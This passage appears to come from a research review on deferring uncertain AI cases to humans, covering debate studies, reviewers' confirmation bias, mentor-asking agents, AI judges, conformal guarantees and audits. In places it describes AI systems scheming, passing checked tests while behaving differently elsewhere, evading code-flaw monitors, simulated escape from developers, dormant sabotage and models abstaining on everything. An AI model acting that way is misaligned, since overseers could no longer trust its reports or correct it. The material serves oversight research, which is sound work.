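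In a debate between a prover and an estimator, an honest prover can provably always win if its argument is stable and its subclaims are solvable. An honest estimator also provably wins on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable, with a comparable amount of computation. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the original, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

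The protocol rejects true claims that have only delicate arguments. For a deferral scheme, this is safer than accepting false claims, but the rejected cases still need an answer. The proofs also treat human answers as the truth, so they do not solve the problem of human blind spots.

### The sandwiching experiment and its reanalysis

Anthropic's 2022 trial used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than specialists. Participants had an ordinary chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model, without debate. Five people worked on 100 questions for each of two tasks, a multiple-choice exam and a reading test with a five-minute limit. The table shows average individual accuracy.

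| | Exam questions | Reading test |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People chatting with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone. But the team gave several reasons not to rely on chat for overseeing more capable systems. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. The results also leave out the best participant on each test, who, without help, did better than the model. And people sometimes accepted false claims with great confidence. On the exam questions, the group's most confident answers, given at 99% confidence, were right only 81% of the time.

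In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had written an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people wrote no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

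A rough calculation supports this. The questions had four options, so if people guessed whenever they did not know the answer, an unaided score of 57.2% implies that they knew the answers to about 43% of them. If they answered those themselves and followed the model on the rest, they would score between 76% and 80%, depending on which of the model's scores applies. They scored 75.4%. The improvement could therefore have happened without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning. The match does not prove that people used this strategy, and longer conversations may reflect harder questions.

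Let $k$ be the share of questions a person knows and $a$ the model's accuracy, and suppose the two are unrelated. This strategy then beats the model by

$$k\,(1-a).$$

With $k = 43\%$, the lead is 18 points when the model is 57% accurate, about four points at 90%, and less than half a point at 99%. However accurate the model becomes, the person still accepts every error it makes on questions they do not know.

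The strategy would be circular in a deferral scheme. The model hands over a case because its confidence is low, and the person, who does not know the answer, adopts the model's. The answer is the same as if the model had kept the case, except that the case is recorded as reviewed by a human.

The reading test was more encouraging. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy, and they argue that the same strategy would have helped little because nobody had time to read the whole story. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and then searching the text for them, which is a real check on the model and resembles the evidence-only help that worked for the fact-checkers.

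### Twenty minutes of research per question

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer and learned that such answers were usually, but not always, correct. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final judgement.

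Half of the participants also saw about six questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the group without the questions 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions it answered, so someone who accepted every answer without research would have done slightly better than either group.

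After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some evidence of which answers were right. Participants often explained that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

When people research an answer and find nothing wrong with it, how much more confident they should become depends on how often their research would expose a wrong answer. Suppose a person starts out 75% confident that an answer is right. If research exposes half of all wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 86%. If it exposes only one wrong answer in ten, their confidence should rise to 77%. Specialists judged that only 39% of the guidance questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely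 to point a non-expert towards the truth, so a search that found nothing was probably weak evidence that the answer was right.

Reviewers have even less reason to trust the model on deferred cases than on others, because an instruction that the AI is usually right may be true of cases overall but misleading about the deferred ones.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply to simple protocols and two-choice questions, and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test multi-round debate. Expert judges might show less of this bias, and better guidance might have helped more. They also did not select questions by the model's confidence, so the experiment tests review of a model's ordinary output and does not directly test deferral.

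Many debate studies use a baseline called consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that the researchers assign, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues recommend a demanding baseline called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it believes. They knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Both baselines are informative for deferred cases. Open consultancy is what a reviewer would get by reading the model's answer, while ordinary consultancy helps show how reviewers do when the model argues for a false answer, as it often will on these cases.

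### Debates judged by people

Debate outperformed consultancy in a newer study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

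Accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, in the statistical sense. In a separate group that heard from a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would also have risen if people had abandoned false beliefs and then guessed. Its percentages correspond to 92 people, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about ten points, too wide to rule out guessing. The evidence is stronger in a larger sample that includes people who read a debate before a group discussion. Their accuracy after the debate was 61.3%.

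People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than confident people. This would be useful if deferred cases are those on which reviewers are unsure, but the difference was not statistically significant. Confidence after the debate was more informative. The 27.6% of judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, while the rest were right about 56% of the time. A designer could therefore let both the model and the reviewer abstain, though at this threshold most cases would remain undecided.

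Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups of judges voted after reading a debate, with each vote weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy further.

A team short of reviewers might replace them with a weaker AI model, but AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues note that their questions had a simple structure and that no subject experts had verified the statements. The debaters argued for fixed answers and had not been trained to exploit the judges.

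Earlier studies found that debate helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the research, debate without such an advantage does not consistently beat a judge who answers directly. They cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic in that work acts more like a checker than an advocate for an assigned side, so the result is not limited to debates between two advocates.

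This condition conflicts with the reason for deferring a case. Deferring to an unaided person helps when the person is better than the model, but debate has mostly worked when the models know more than the judge. In the fact-checking study, the raters already did better than the model on the deferred sentences, so they may have learned little from a debate between two copies of it. On the mixed questions that Xu and colleagues tested, the AI was more accurate than individual people, so they could have learned something from a debate. But the debate would have had to raise their accuracy by more than nine points before deferring to one person was better than keeping the AI's answer. A gain that large could be possible if models are better at exposing flaws in an answer than at choosing the right one, which a designer would need to test on the deferred cases.

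### When the model pulls further ahead

A reviewer's ability stays roughly the same while models improve, so a method that works today may stop working. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. Language models played both roles in four games: a debate, a search for hidden flaws in code, the party game Mafia, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developers.

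They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. For each game, they estimated how skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight rise with a model's general rating. They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every link has to succeed, so a chain of three links that each work 90% of the time works only 73% of the time.

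With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of links, estimated success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate estimate is 1.7 percentage points above chance. It is far higher than the others only because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

The trends for debate are more encouraging than that figure. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, evasion of oversight improved faster than detection as models' general ability increased, mainly because stronger models more often produced hidden flaws that worked. Engels and colleagues caution that their games are simplified, and that they prompted the models to deceive instead of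 training them to. No people took part, so the percentages do not predict how well human reviewers would do.

### Using a challenge to decide what to defer

A debate-like exchange can also determine which cases to defer. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model defend an answer by breaking it into three to five claims, while a second model questioned the weakest. The system treated an answer as reliable if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues suggest sending the remaining cases to a stronger model or a person, but did not test that step.

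With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioning, the system accepted answers to 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Of those answers, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. Asking Sonnet eight times and accepting only unanimous answers did better, with 91.5% accuracy on the 72% of questions it accepted, but it took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

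The two triggers can complement each other, because the exchange detects some errors that the model repeats in every sample. On 12 questions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times, and the exchange flagged eight of those questions. It also flagged 27 unanimous right answers, so using both triggers would send more work to reviewers.

With the same pair of models on Humanity's Last Exam, accepted answers were right less often than the others, at 15.2% compared with about 22%. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. Detecting this reversal requires knowing the correct answers, because it means comparing the accuracy of accepted and rejected answers, although Sedoc and colleagues describe it as a warning sign that needs no ground truth. A human reviewer could show the same pattern. In an experiment by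 Recchia and colleagues, one freelancer found a legal question too hard to resolve and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

The protocol also assumes that the first model honestly defends its best answer, so it offers little protection against a model that tries to avoid review.

### Tests on deferred cases

None of these debate experiments combined a working trigger with human judges. The closest test is in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where seeing two opposing fact-checks did not make people more accurate on the deferred sentences. The two sides did not rebut each other and had not been trained to win, so the result is only weak evidence about longer exchanges. Xu and colleagues split low-confidence questions into parts, which also brought no overall improvement. However, their method gave people the parts that the model was unsure of, whereas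 recursive debate would lead them to the part in dispute.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two experts work together to resolve their disagreement. Its questions come closer to deferred cases because they are beyond the judge's own ability. But a model would not necessarily defer the questions that are hard for a judge. If it deferred only when its confidence was low, it would still answer questions that it gets confidently wrong and the judge cannot answer.

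Its comparison groups would suit a test on deferred cases. One group of judges works without help, and another reads arguments that two experts wrote independently. If debate does no better than the independent arguments, its benefit comes from hearing two opinions rather than from the exchange. The test should also include a group that reads only the model's own answer and argument, and calculate the score for accepting every answer the model withheld. With individual accuracy near 60%, detecting a ten-point improvement would take about 350 judgements in each group, nearly four times as many as Carro and colleagues had for their main debate result.

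## Deciding what to do with a case nobody can judge

Suppose an AI agent managing a company's database proposes to delete 40,000 customer records as duplicates. It is only 55% confident, and the engineer who receives the request cannot tell whether the records are duplicates. Asking the engineer achieves nothing, because a reviewer who can only guess adds no information. The agent still has to do something. It can refuse, wait, take a reversible step, find a better-placed expert, run a mechanical check or rely on another AI.

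### Refusing

Refusing is better than guessing when doing nothing is safe. Keeping the duplicates wastes some storage, but a wrong deletion could destroy data the company cannot recover. The engineer can compare these outcomes without knowing whether the agent is right.

Untreated bacterial meningitis can be fatal within hours. If neither the model nor the doctor can tell from the first examination whether a patient has it, refusing to decide leaves the patient without antibiotics. Suppose that failing to treat a patient who has the disease does 100 times as much harm as treating one who does not. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the chance of disease is above about 1%. A doctor who has no idea whether that chance is 10% or 60% can still choose correctly without a diagnosis, because treatment is the safer default at either probability.

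Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can always abstain safely. On each round it either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy that can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its results change gradually as inputs become less familiar. If some inputs can be extremely unfamiliar, an agent that acts on the first round without checking how familiar the input is can have an infinite expected loss.

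If every input in this model is very unfamiliar, the agent cannot tell whether acting always earns 1 or is disastrous, and abstaining gives it no evidence either way. Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should then abstain every time, even though this gives up all the benefit if acting would always have earned 1. A system that refuses a whole class of cases will not learn to handle them unless someone supplies evidence from elsewhere.

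A model can learn to abstain without losing many right answers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model to abstain cut its wrong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 79% of questions to about 9%, while its right answers fell by only about three percentage points. But a simpler training method made a smaller model abstain on every training question. Where doing nothing is safe, a model that always abstains has a perfect safety record, so a team also has to measure the useful work lost to abstention.

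### Getting the missing information

Sometimes nobody can judge a case only because information is missing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah, how much or why. A reviewer would have to guess these details, but the user can supply them in one message.

"Informed abstention" is a proposed pause that blocks an agent's next action, identifies what is missing, and leads to a question, one limited check or a handover. The pause is triggered by what the action requires rather than by the model's confidence, so it can stop even a confident agent from paying the wrong person named Sarah.

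In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised tasks was 75% to 92%. About one hazardous action in ten still got through, so a team could not rely on pauses alone where a single mistake would be disastrous. Agents also have little incentive to pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

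If the user cannot supply the missing fact, a specialist might. Asking one costs more and takes longer, and it improves on a guess only if the specialist does better than chance on cases of this kind. Seniority and overall accuracy are weak evidence of that. A team can instead test specialists on old cases that were just as puzzling at the time but whose answers are now known. If nobody does better than chance on those, escalating the case is no better than guessing.

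### Waiting and reversible steps

Waiting makes sense when the answer is likely to arrive on its own, as when a biopsy result is due. Let $e$ be the chance that a guess is wrong, $C$ the cost of a wrong decision, $w$ the cost of each day's delay and $h$ the chance on any day that the answer arrives. The average wait is $1/h$ days, so waiting is cheaper than guessing when

$$h > \frac{w}{eC}.$$

Suppose a mistake has a loss of 100, each day of delay adds a loss of 5, and a guess is wrong half the time. Waiting then has a lower expected loss than guessing if the answer has more than a 10% chance of arriving each day. If the answer will never arrive, waiting amounts to refusing to answer, with a loss that grows every day. Such cases can go unnoticed in a long queue, so each delay needs a deadline and a decision about what happens when it passes.

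A reversible step can produce the missing evidence. The company could hide the 40,000 records for a month before deleting them and see whether any customer complains. The value of such a step depends on how reliably it reveals harm. Suppose a software update is equally likely to bring a benefit worth 1 and to do damage worth 3. Releasing it to everyone is worth −1 on average, and refusing is worth 0. Suppose the company instead releases it to 1% of users first, then withdraws it if the trial reveals damage and releases it to everyone otherwise. This plan is worth about 0.49 if the trial always reveals damage. If the trial reveals damage only half the time, the plan is worth about −0.26, which is worse than refusing.

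Releasing an update in stages can work even when nobody can judge it by reading its code, because people notice a crash more easily than its cause. It would fail against sabotage that stays inactive until the full release. Some steps are also less reversible than they look. Nobody can recall a message once someone has read it, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite evidence that individually safe tool calls can do harm in sequence.

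### Agents that ask a mentor

Some theoretical work studies agents that hand control to a trusted person or policy, called a mentor, when they would otherwise have to guess. If one untried action leads to lasting good and another to lasting harm, and the agent has no way to tell them apart, it cannot be safe if it learns only by trial and error. A mentor can show it which action to take.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent in an unknown environment. It starts with a large set of models of the world, one of which is true, and updates its belief in each as evidence arrives. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%, and finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much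 better than this plan, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. Their safety result covers any event $E$ that has not happened yet, as long as a program with limited time and memory could recognise it. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent will never be the one to cause $E$ for the first time. Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is its initial belief in one particular false model.

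The proof relies on that false model, which is a copy of the true world except that all reward stops forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the copy predicts everything as well as the true model does, so no evidence can count against it. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either picks something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even know that it is dangerous.

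The guarantee holds only if the agent is extremely cautious. If the agent's initial belief in the copy is 0.1%, $\beta$ has to be 99.995% to keep the risk at or below 5%. In general, the agent also needs far too much computation to be built.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a similar result for a simpler agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a huge loss, $-L$, is possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, anything new offers it little and might cost it a great deal. It hands over to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. If the shortest program that recognises a catastrophe is $K$ bits long, the guarantee requires

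$$L \ge 2^{K+C}$$

for some constant $C$, so each extra bit doubles the loss that the agent must believe possible. This agent is not computable either, and it also avoids unprecedented events that would be good.

The approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require reasoning about every possible world. On each of $T$ rounds, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances on each round, and the goal is to bring that product close to the mentor's. Small risks matter because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

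This goal cannot be achieved without further assumptions. If the agent asks on a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into sections, each with its own safe action, and use far more sections than the agent has questions. The agent has to guess in most of them, and over enough rounds its wrong guesses almost certainly lead to a catastrophe.

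The agent can succeed if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. It mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor when the current input is too far from every earlier input on which it saw the mentor take the action it now plans to take. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As $T$ grows, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds on which the agent asks.

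*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward where some actions have permanent effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and chooses their own actions throughout, so an agent that ruins its situation early gets no credit for then acting as well as it can.

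The method needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. It may also ask questions very often. If ten numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{21/22}$. For a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, before constant factors.

None of these results makes an agent safer than its mentor. If the mentor avoids catastrophe only 60% of the time, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly still causes one 40% of the time. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee likewise does not protect against a catastrophe the mentor causes. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

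Ebtekar and Cohen point out, however, that the mentor only needs to know a safe action and does not have to recognise danger. An engineer who cannot tell whether a new control program is safe may know that the old one is, and can keep it running. The theory therefore supports handing over a case that nobody can judge if the person who receives it knows a safe default and is free to choose it. It does not support a scheme in which the person must approve or reject the model's proposal but cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. The mentor also has to act in whatever situation the agent has created, and the old control program may not help if the agent has already overheated the reactor.

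### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can trust an answer without trusting whoever produced it. Suppose an AI writes a 500-page proof that no algorithm can solve a certain problem in fewer than a given number of steps. Few people could check it by hand, but the AI can also write it in a form that the proof checker Lean can test.

A Lean proof states a theorem in an exact language and gives every step of the argument. A small program at the core of Lean checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. This check does not depend on the length of the proof or the motives of the AI that wrote it, so a mathematician who cannot follow the argument can still rely on the result.

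Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. In this example, that includes checking how it defines an algorithm and which steps it counts. If the definition left out some kinds of algorithm, Lean would accept a proof of a limit that did not apply to them.

The same problem arises with software. Suppose a team asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the team must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A statement of the requirements is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can check it more easily. Writing the statement takes skill, though, and if it is wrong, even a machine-checked proof doesn't show that the program does what the team wanted.

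To check an AI agent's plan this way, a designer would need an exact definition of harm. Cohen and Hutter start from the view that defining every bad outcome is infeasible in a complex environment. There is also no proof checker for whether a patient has a disease, whether a post is hateful or whether a strategy is wise. A machine can sometimes check part of these cases, such as whether a quotation appears in its source, but the rest still needs a judge.

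### Relying on another AI

That judge could be another AI. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, sets out conditions for relying on AIs in this way. It is mainly about letting AIs do almost all the work of managing AI risk, but much of it also applies to handing over single tasks.

One condition is that the AIs are not scheming, or secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also be aligned and competent on work that people cannot check, which requires good judgement where feedback is poor or absent. They must stay that way through the equivalent of many years of work. Redwood Research favours using AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and are harder to oversee.

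One objection is that people can't confirm these conditions, because if nobody can judge a case, nobody can check an AI's judgement of it either. Redwood Research accepts much of this. Many of its proposed tests rely on human judgement, which it says might be poor, and people may need years to check a project that amounts to years of work. Its essay also mostly assumes that other methods have already ruled out scheming, since a scheming AI could behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

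It proposes measuring how well an AI's judgement carries over from cases that people can check. Developers could train an AI under deliberately weak supervision, then use better supervision to see how it does on harder tasks. They could keep a well-understood field out of its training data and ask it to do research in that field, or test whether it can reproduce unpublished findings. If its judgement stays good as the tasks move further from its training, it will probably stay good a little further.

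This argument is reasonable for many cases. One set of tests can support thousands of later decisions, so a team can spend months on it. The AI also only has to do better than guessing. If an AI judge is right on 80% of the hardest cases with known answers and human reviewers are right on 50%, the AI is probably the better choice for slightly harder ones. The argument fails if the AI has something to gain by misleading people, because it would then make sure to do well on the cases they can check.

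An honest AI judge can still share the model's mistakes. Suppose the model is right on 60% of the cases it defers, and the judge approves 80% of its right answers. If the judge also rejects 80% of the wrong ones, 86% of the answers it approves are right. If the judge has similar training to the model and rejects only 25% of the wrong ones, that figure falls to 62%, barely above the 60% without a judge. The second judge also approves more answers overall (78% rather than 56%), so a team could easily mistake its frequent agreement with the model for reliability. Debate between AIs does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which side is right.

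AI judges are most useful for large numbers of small, reversible decisions whose results eventually show who was right. For a single irreversible decision, the only evidence is the judge's record on other cases, and refusing is better if doing nothing is safe.

### A decision procedure

A designer should settle what happens to such cases before the first one arrives, because a reviewer with a full queue will probably just guess. The following order uses the cheapest and most reliable options first:

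1. Look for a check. If the user, a record or a mechanical test can supply what is missing, pause the task and use it. If the check is a formal proof, have a person read the statement it proves.
2. If someone can undo the action, and any harm would show while they still can, take the smallest useful step and set a date to review it.
3. Otherwise, compare the cost of delay with the cost of a wrong guess. Wait if an answer or a better-placed expert is likely to arrive soon enough, and set a deadline.
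4. If nothing arrives and the stakes are low, use an AI judge that has done better than the reviewers on the hardest cases with known answers.
5. If the stakes are high, refuse if doing nothing is safe. If it is not, choose the action that would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong.
6. In every case that ends at step 4 or 5, record that no person verified the answer.

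## Testing what safety claim a deferral scheme supports

A record of which answers nobody verified matters when a designer has to tell a customer or a regulator how safe the scheme is. The table lists the claims a designer might make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely errs on the cases it accepts | Correct answers for a random sample of accepted cases | Auditors who miss errors |
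| Model and human together rarely err | Correct answers for accepted and deferred cases, and the reviewers' own answers to the deferred ones | Reviewers who do worse on real cases than on test cases |
| System error stays low when the mix of cases changes | Error rates for each kind of case, for both model and reviewers | A kind of case that the tests left out |
| System error stays low when training rewards the model for satisfying its overseers | Correct answers that the overseers did not supply, and determined attempts to get errors past them | Errors that the overseers approve and nobody else detects |

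### Guarantees for accepted cases

The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv picks a confidence threshold using labelled cases that the model did not see in training:

1. Sort the cases by the model's confidence.
2. Choose a trial threshold and count the errors among the $m$ cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate.
4. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it. Then repeat from step 2.

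If there are $k$ errors, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

If the true error rate were $b$, a sample with $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta$. Each threshold tried is another chance to be misled by luck, so the method divides the total risk it allows among the trials. With 5,000 labelled cases, it tries 13 thresholds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

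Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended this kind of guarantee to other measures of harm, such as the share of a tumour that a model fails to mark. The loss on each case must have a maximum, taken here as 1, and must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. With $n$ labelled cases and a target of $\alpha$, the designer chooses the least cautious setting for which

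$$\frac{\text{total loss on the labelled cases} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next case. With 999 labelled cases and a target of 5%, the total loss can be at most 49. The expected loss on the next case is then no more than 5%.

The simplest loss for deferral is 1 when the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Limiting the average loss to 5% means that wrong accepted answers can make up at most 5% of all cases, including deferred ones. If the system accepts only half of the cases, up to 10% of its accepted answers could be wrong.

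Selective risk does not fit the original method, because raising the threshold can remove right answers faster than wrong ones and so push the error rate up. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, handles this by measuring how far the threshold moves when one labelled case is left out. Let $K$ be the largest such move, counted in places in the confidence ranking. At coverage $\phi$, the error rate on accepted cases is then at most

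$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{\phi\,(n+1)}.$$

The published result omits the division by $\phi$, which its loss requires. With 5,000 labelled cases, a target of 2%, coverage of 80% and an average $K$ of 10, the limit is about 2.5%. A designer can estimate $K$ by resampling the labelled cases. $K$ tends to be small when the confidence score ranks cases well.

Conformal guarantees hold on average over many possible sets of labelled cases, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound holds with a stated probability for the threshold actually chosen. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their conformal method on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits therefore exceeded the target, although some of that spread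 comes from the limited number of test images.

All these methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. Conformal methods need the labelled cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that the model has to stay fixed. A team that retrains the model therefore has to choose the threshold again.

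None of these guarantees covers the deferred cases. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv's system accepted almost 60% of images with an error of at most 2%, so the accepted images add at most about 1.2 percentage points to the system's overall error. The other 40% or so could add from zero to roughly 40 points, depending on who answers them.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses a conformal method to decide which cases to defer and to which expert. For each case, the model produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has a single label, the system accepts it. Otherwise it sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart.

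This still leaves two gaps. The 95% is an average over all cases, so if half of the sets have one label and the larger sets always contain the right label, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. The expert's record also comes from all cases with those labels, including ones that are easy to tell apart. A doctor who usually distinguishes two skin conditions may not do so on the images where the model's set includes both.

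### Random audits of accepted cases

Once the system is running, an auditor can check a random sample of accepted cases. If the true error rate is $b$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-b)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $b$, which is about 1% for 300 error-free cases and 0.1% for 3,000. If the auditor finds three errors in 300 cases, the bound is about 2.6%.

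This assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only a share $v$ of them, the chance of finding none is $(1-vb)^n$, and the bound grows by a factor of $1/v$.

| Accepted cases checked, no errors found | Auditor notices every error | Auditor notices half | Auditor notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The same correction applies to the threshold guarantees. If the people who labelled the data missed half of the model's errors, a guaranteed error rate of 2% could really be 4%.

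The auditor's accuracy also needs testing. Suppose the team hides 20 known errors in the sample and the auditor finds ten. The true detection rate could be as low as 30%. If the auditor finds no other errors in 300 cases, the upper bound on the error rate therefore rises from 1% to about 3.3%, with 90% confidence in the combined result. Auditors, like reviewers, should answer before they see the model's answer.

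An average detection rate can also hide a type of error that auditors never notice, and checking more cases gives no upper bound on how common that type is.

### Planted cases among the deferred ones

A team can test reviewers on deferred cases by planting cases with known answers in the reviewers' queue. The best ones are past cases that the same trigger deferred and whose answers became known later, such as scans followed by a biopsy. They should arrive with the usual hand-over message, assistance and time limit, and reviewers should not be able to tell them from the rest. If reviewers get 170 of 200 right, the 95% lower bound on their accuracy for cases of this kind is about 80%.

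Real deferred cases may be harder, since planted cases are by definition ones that somebody managed to settle. Suppose reviewers are right on a share $p$ of the planted cases, and a share $u$ of the real ones resembles none of them. Ignoring sampling error, the reviewers' true accuracy lies between

$$(1-u)\,p \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,p + u.$$

With $p = 85\%$ and $u = 30\%$, the range is about 60% to 90%. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model would have been right on 60% of those it deferred. The planted test suggests that deferral raises system accuracy by five points, but the true gain could be zero.

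A bad score is more informative than a good one, because reviewers who fail on easy planted cases will probably fail on hard ones. Sorting the planted cases by difficulty also shows whether accuracy falls as cases get harder. If it drops from 95% on the easiest third to 65% on the hardest, the overall average is a poor guide to cases that are harder still.

When reviewers judge an AI agent's proposed actions, the team should plant both harmful and harmless proposals. Planting many harmful proposals speeds up the test but may make reviewers more watchful than usual. If one in every 200 reviews is of a planted harmful proposal, collecting 60 such reviews takes 12,000 reviews in total.

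### Qualifying a workflow with human review included

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole workflow instead of the model alone. Its framework, READY, sets a confidence threshold on one half of the cases, freezes it, and tests it on the other half. The workflow qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its success rate reaches the target.

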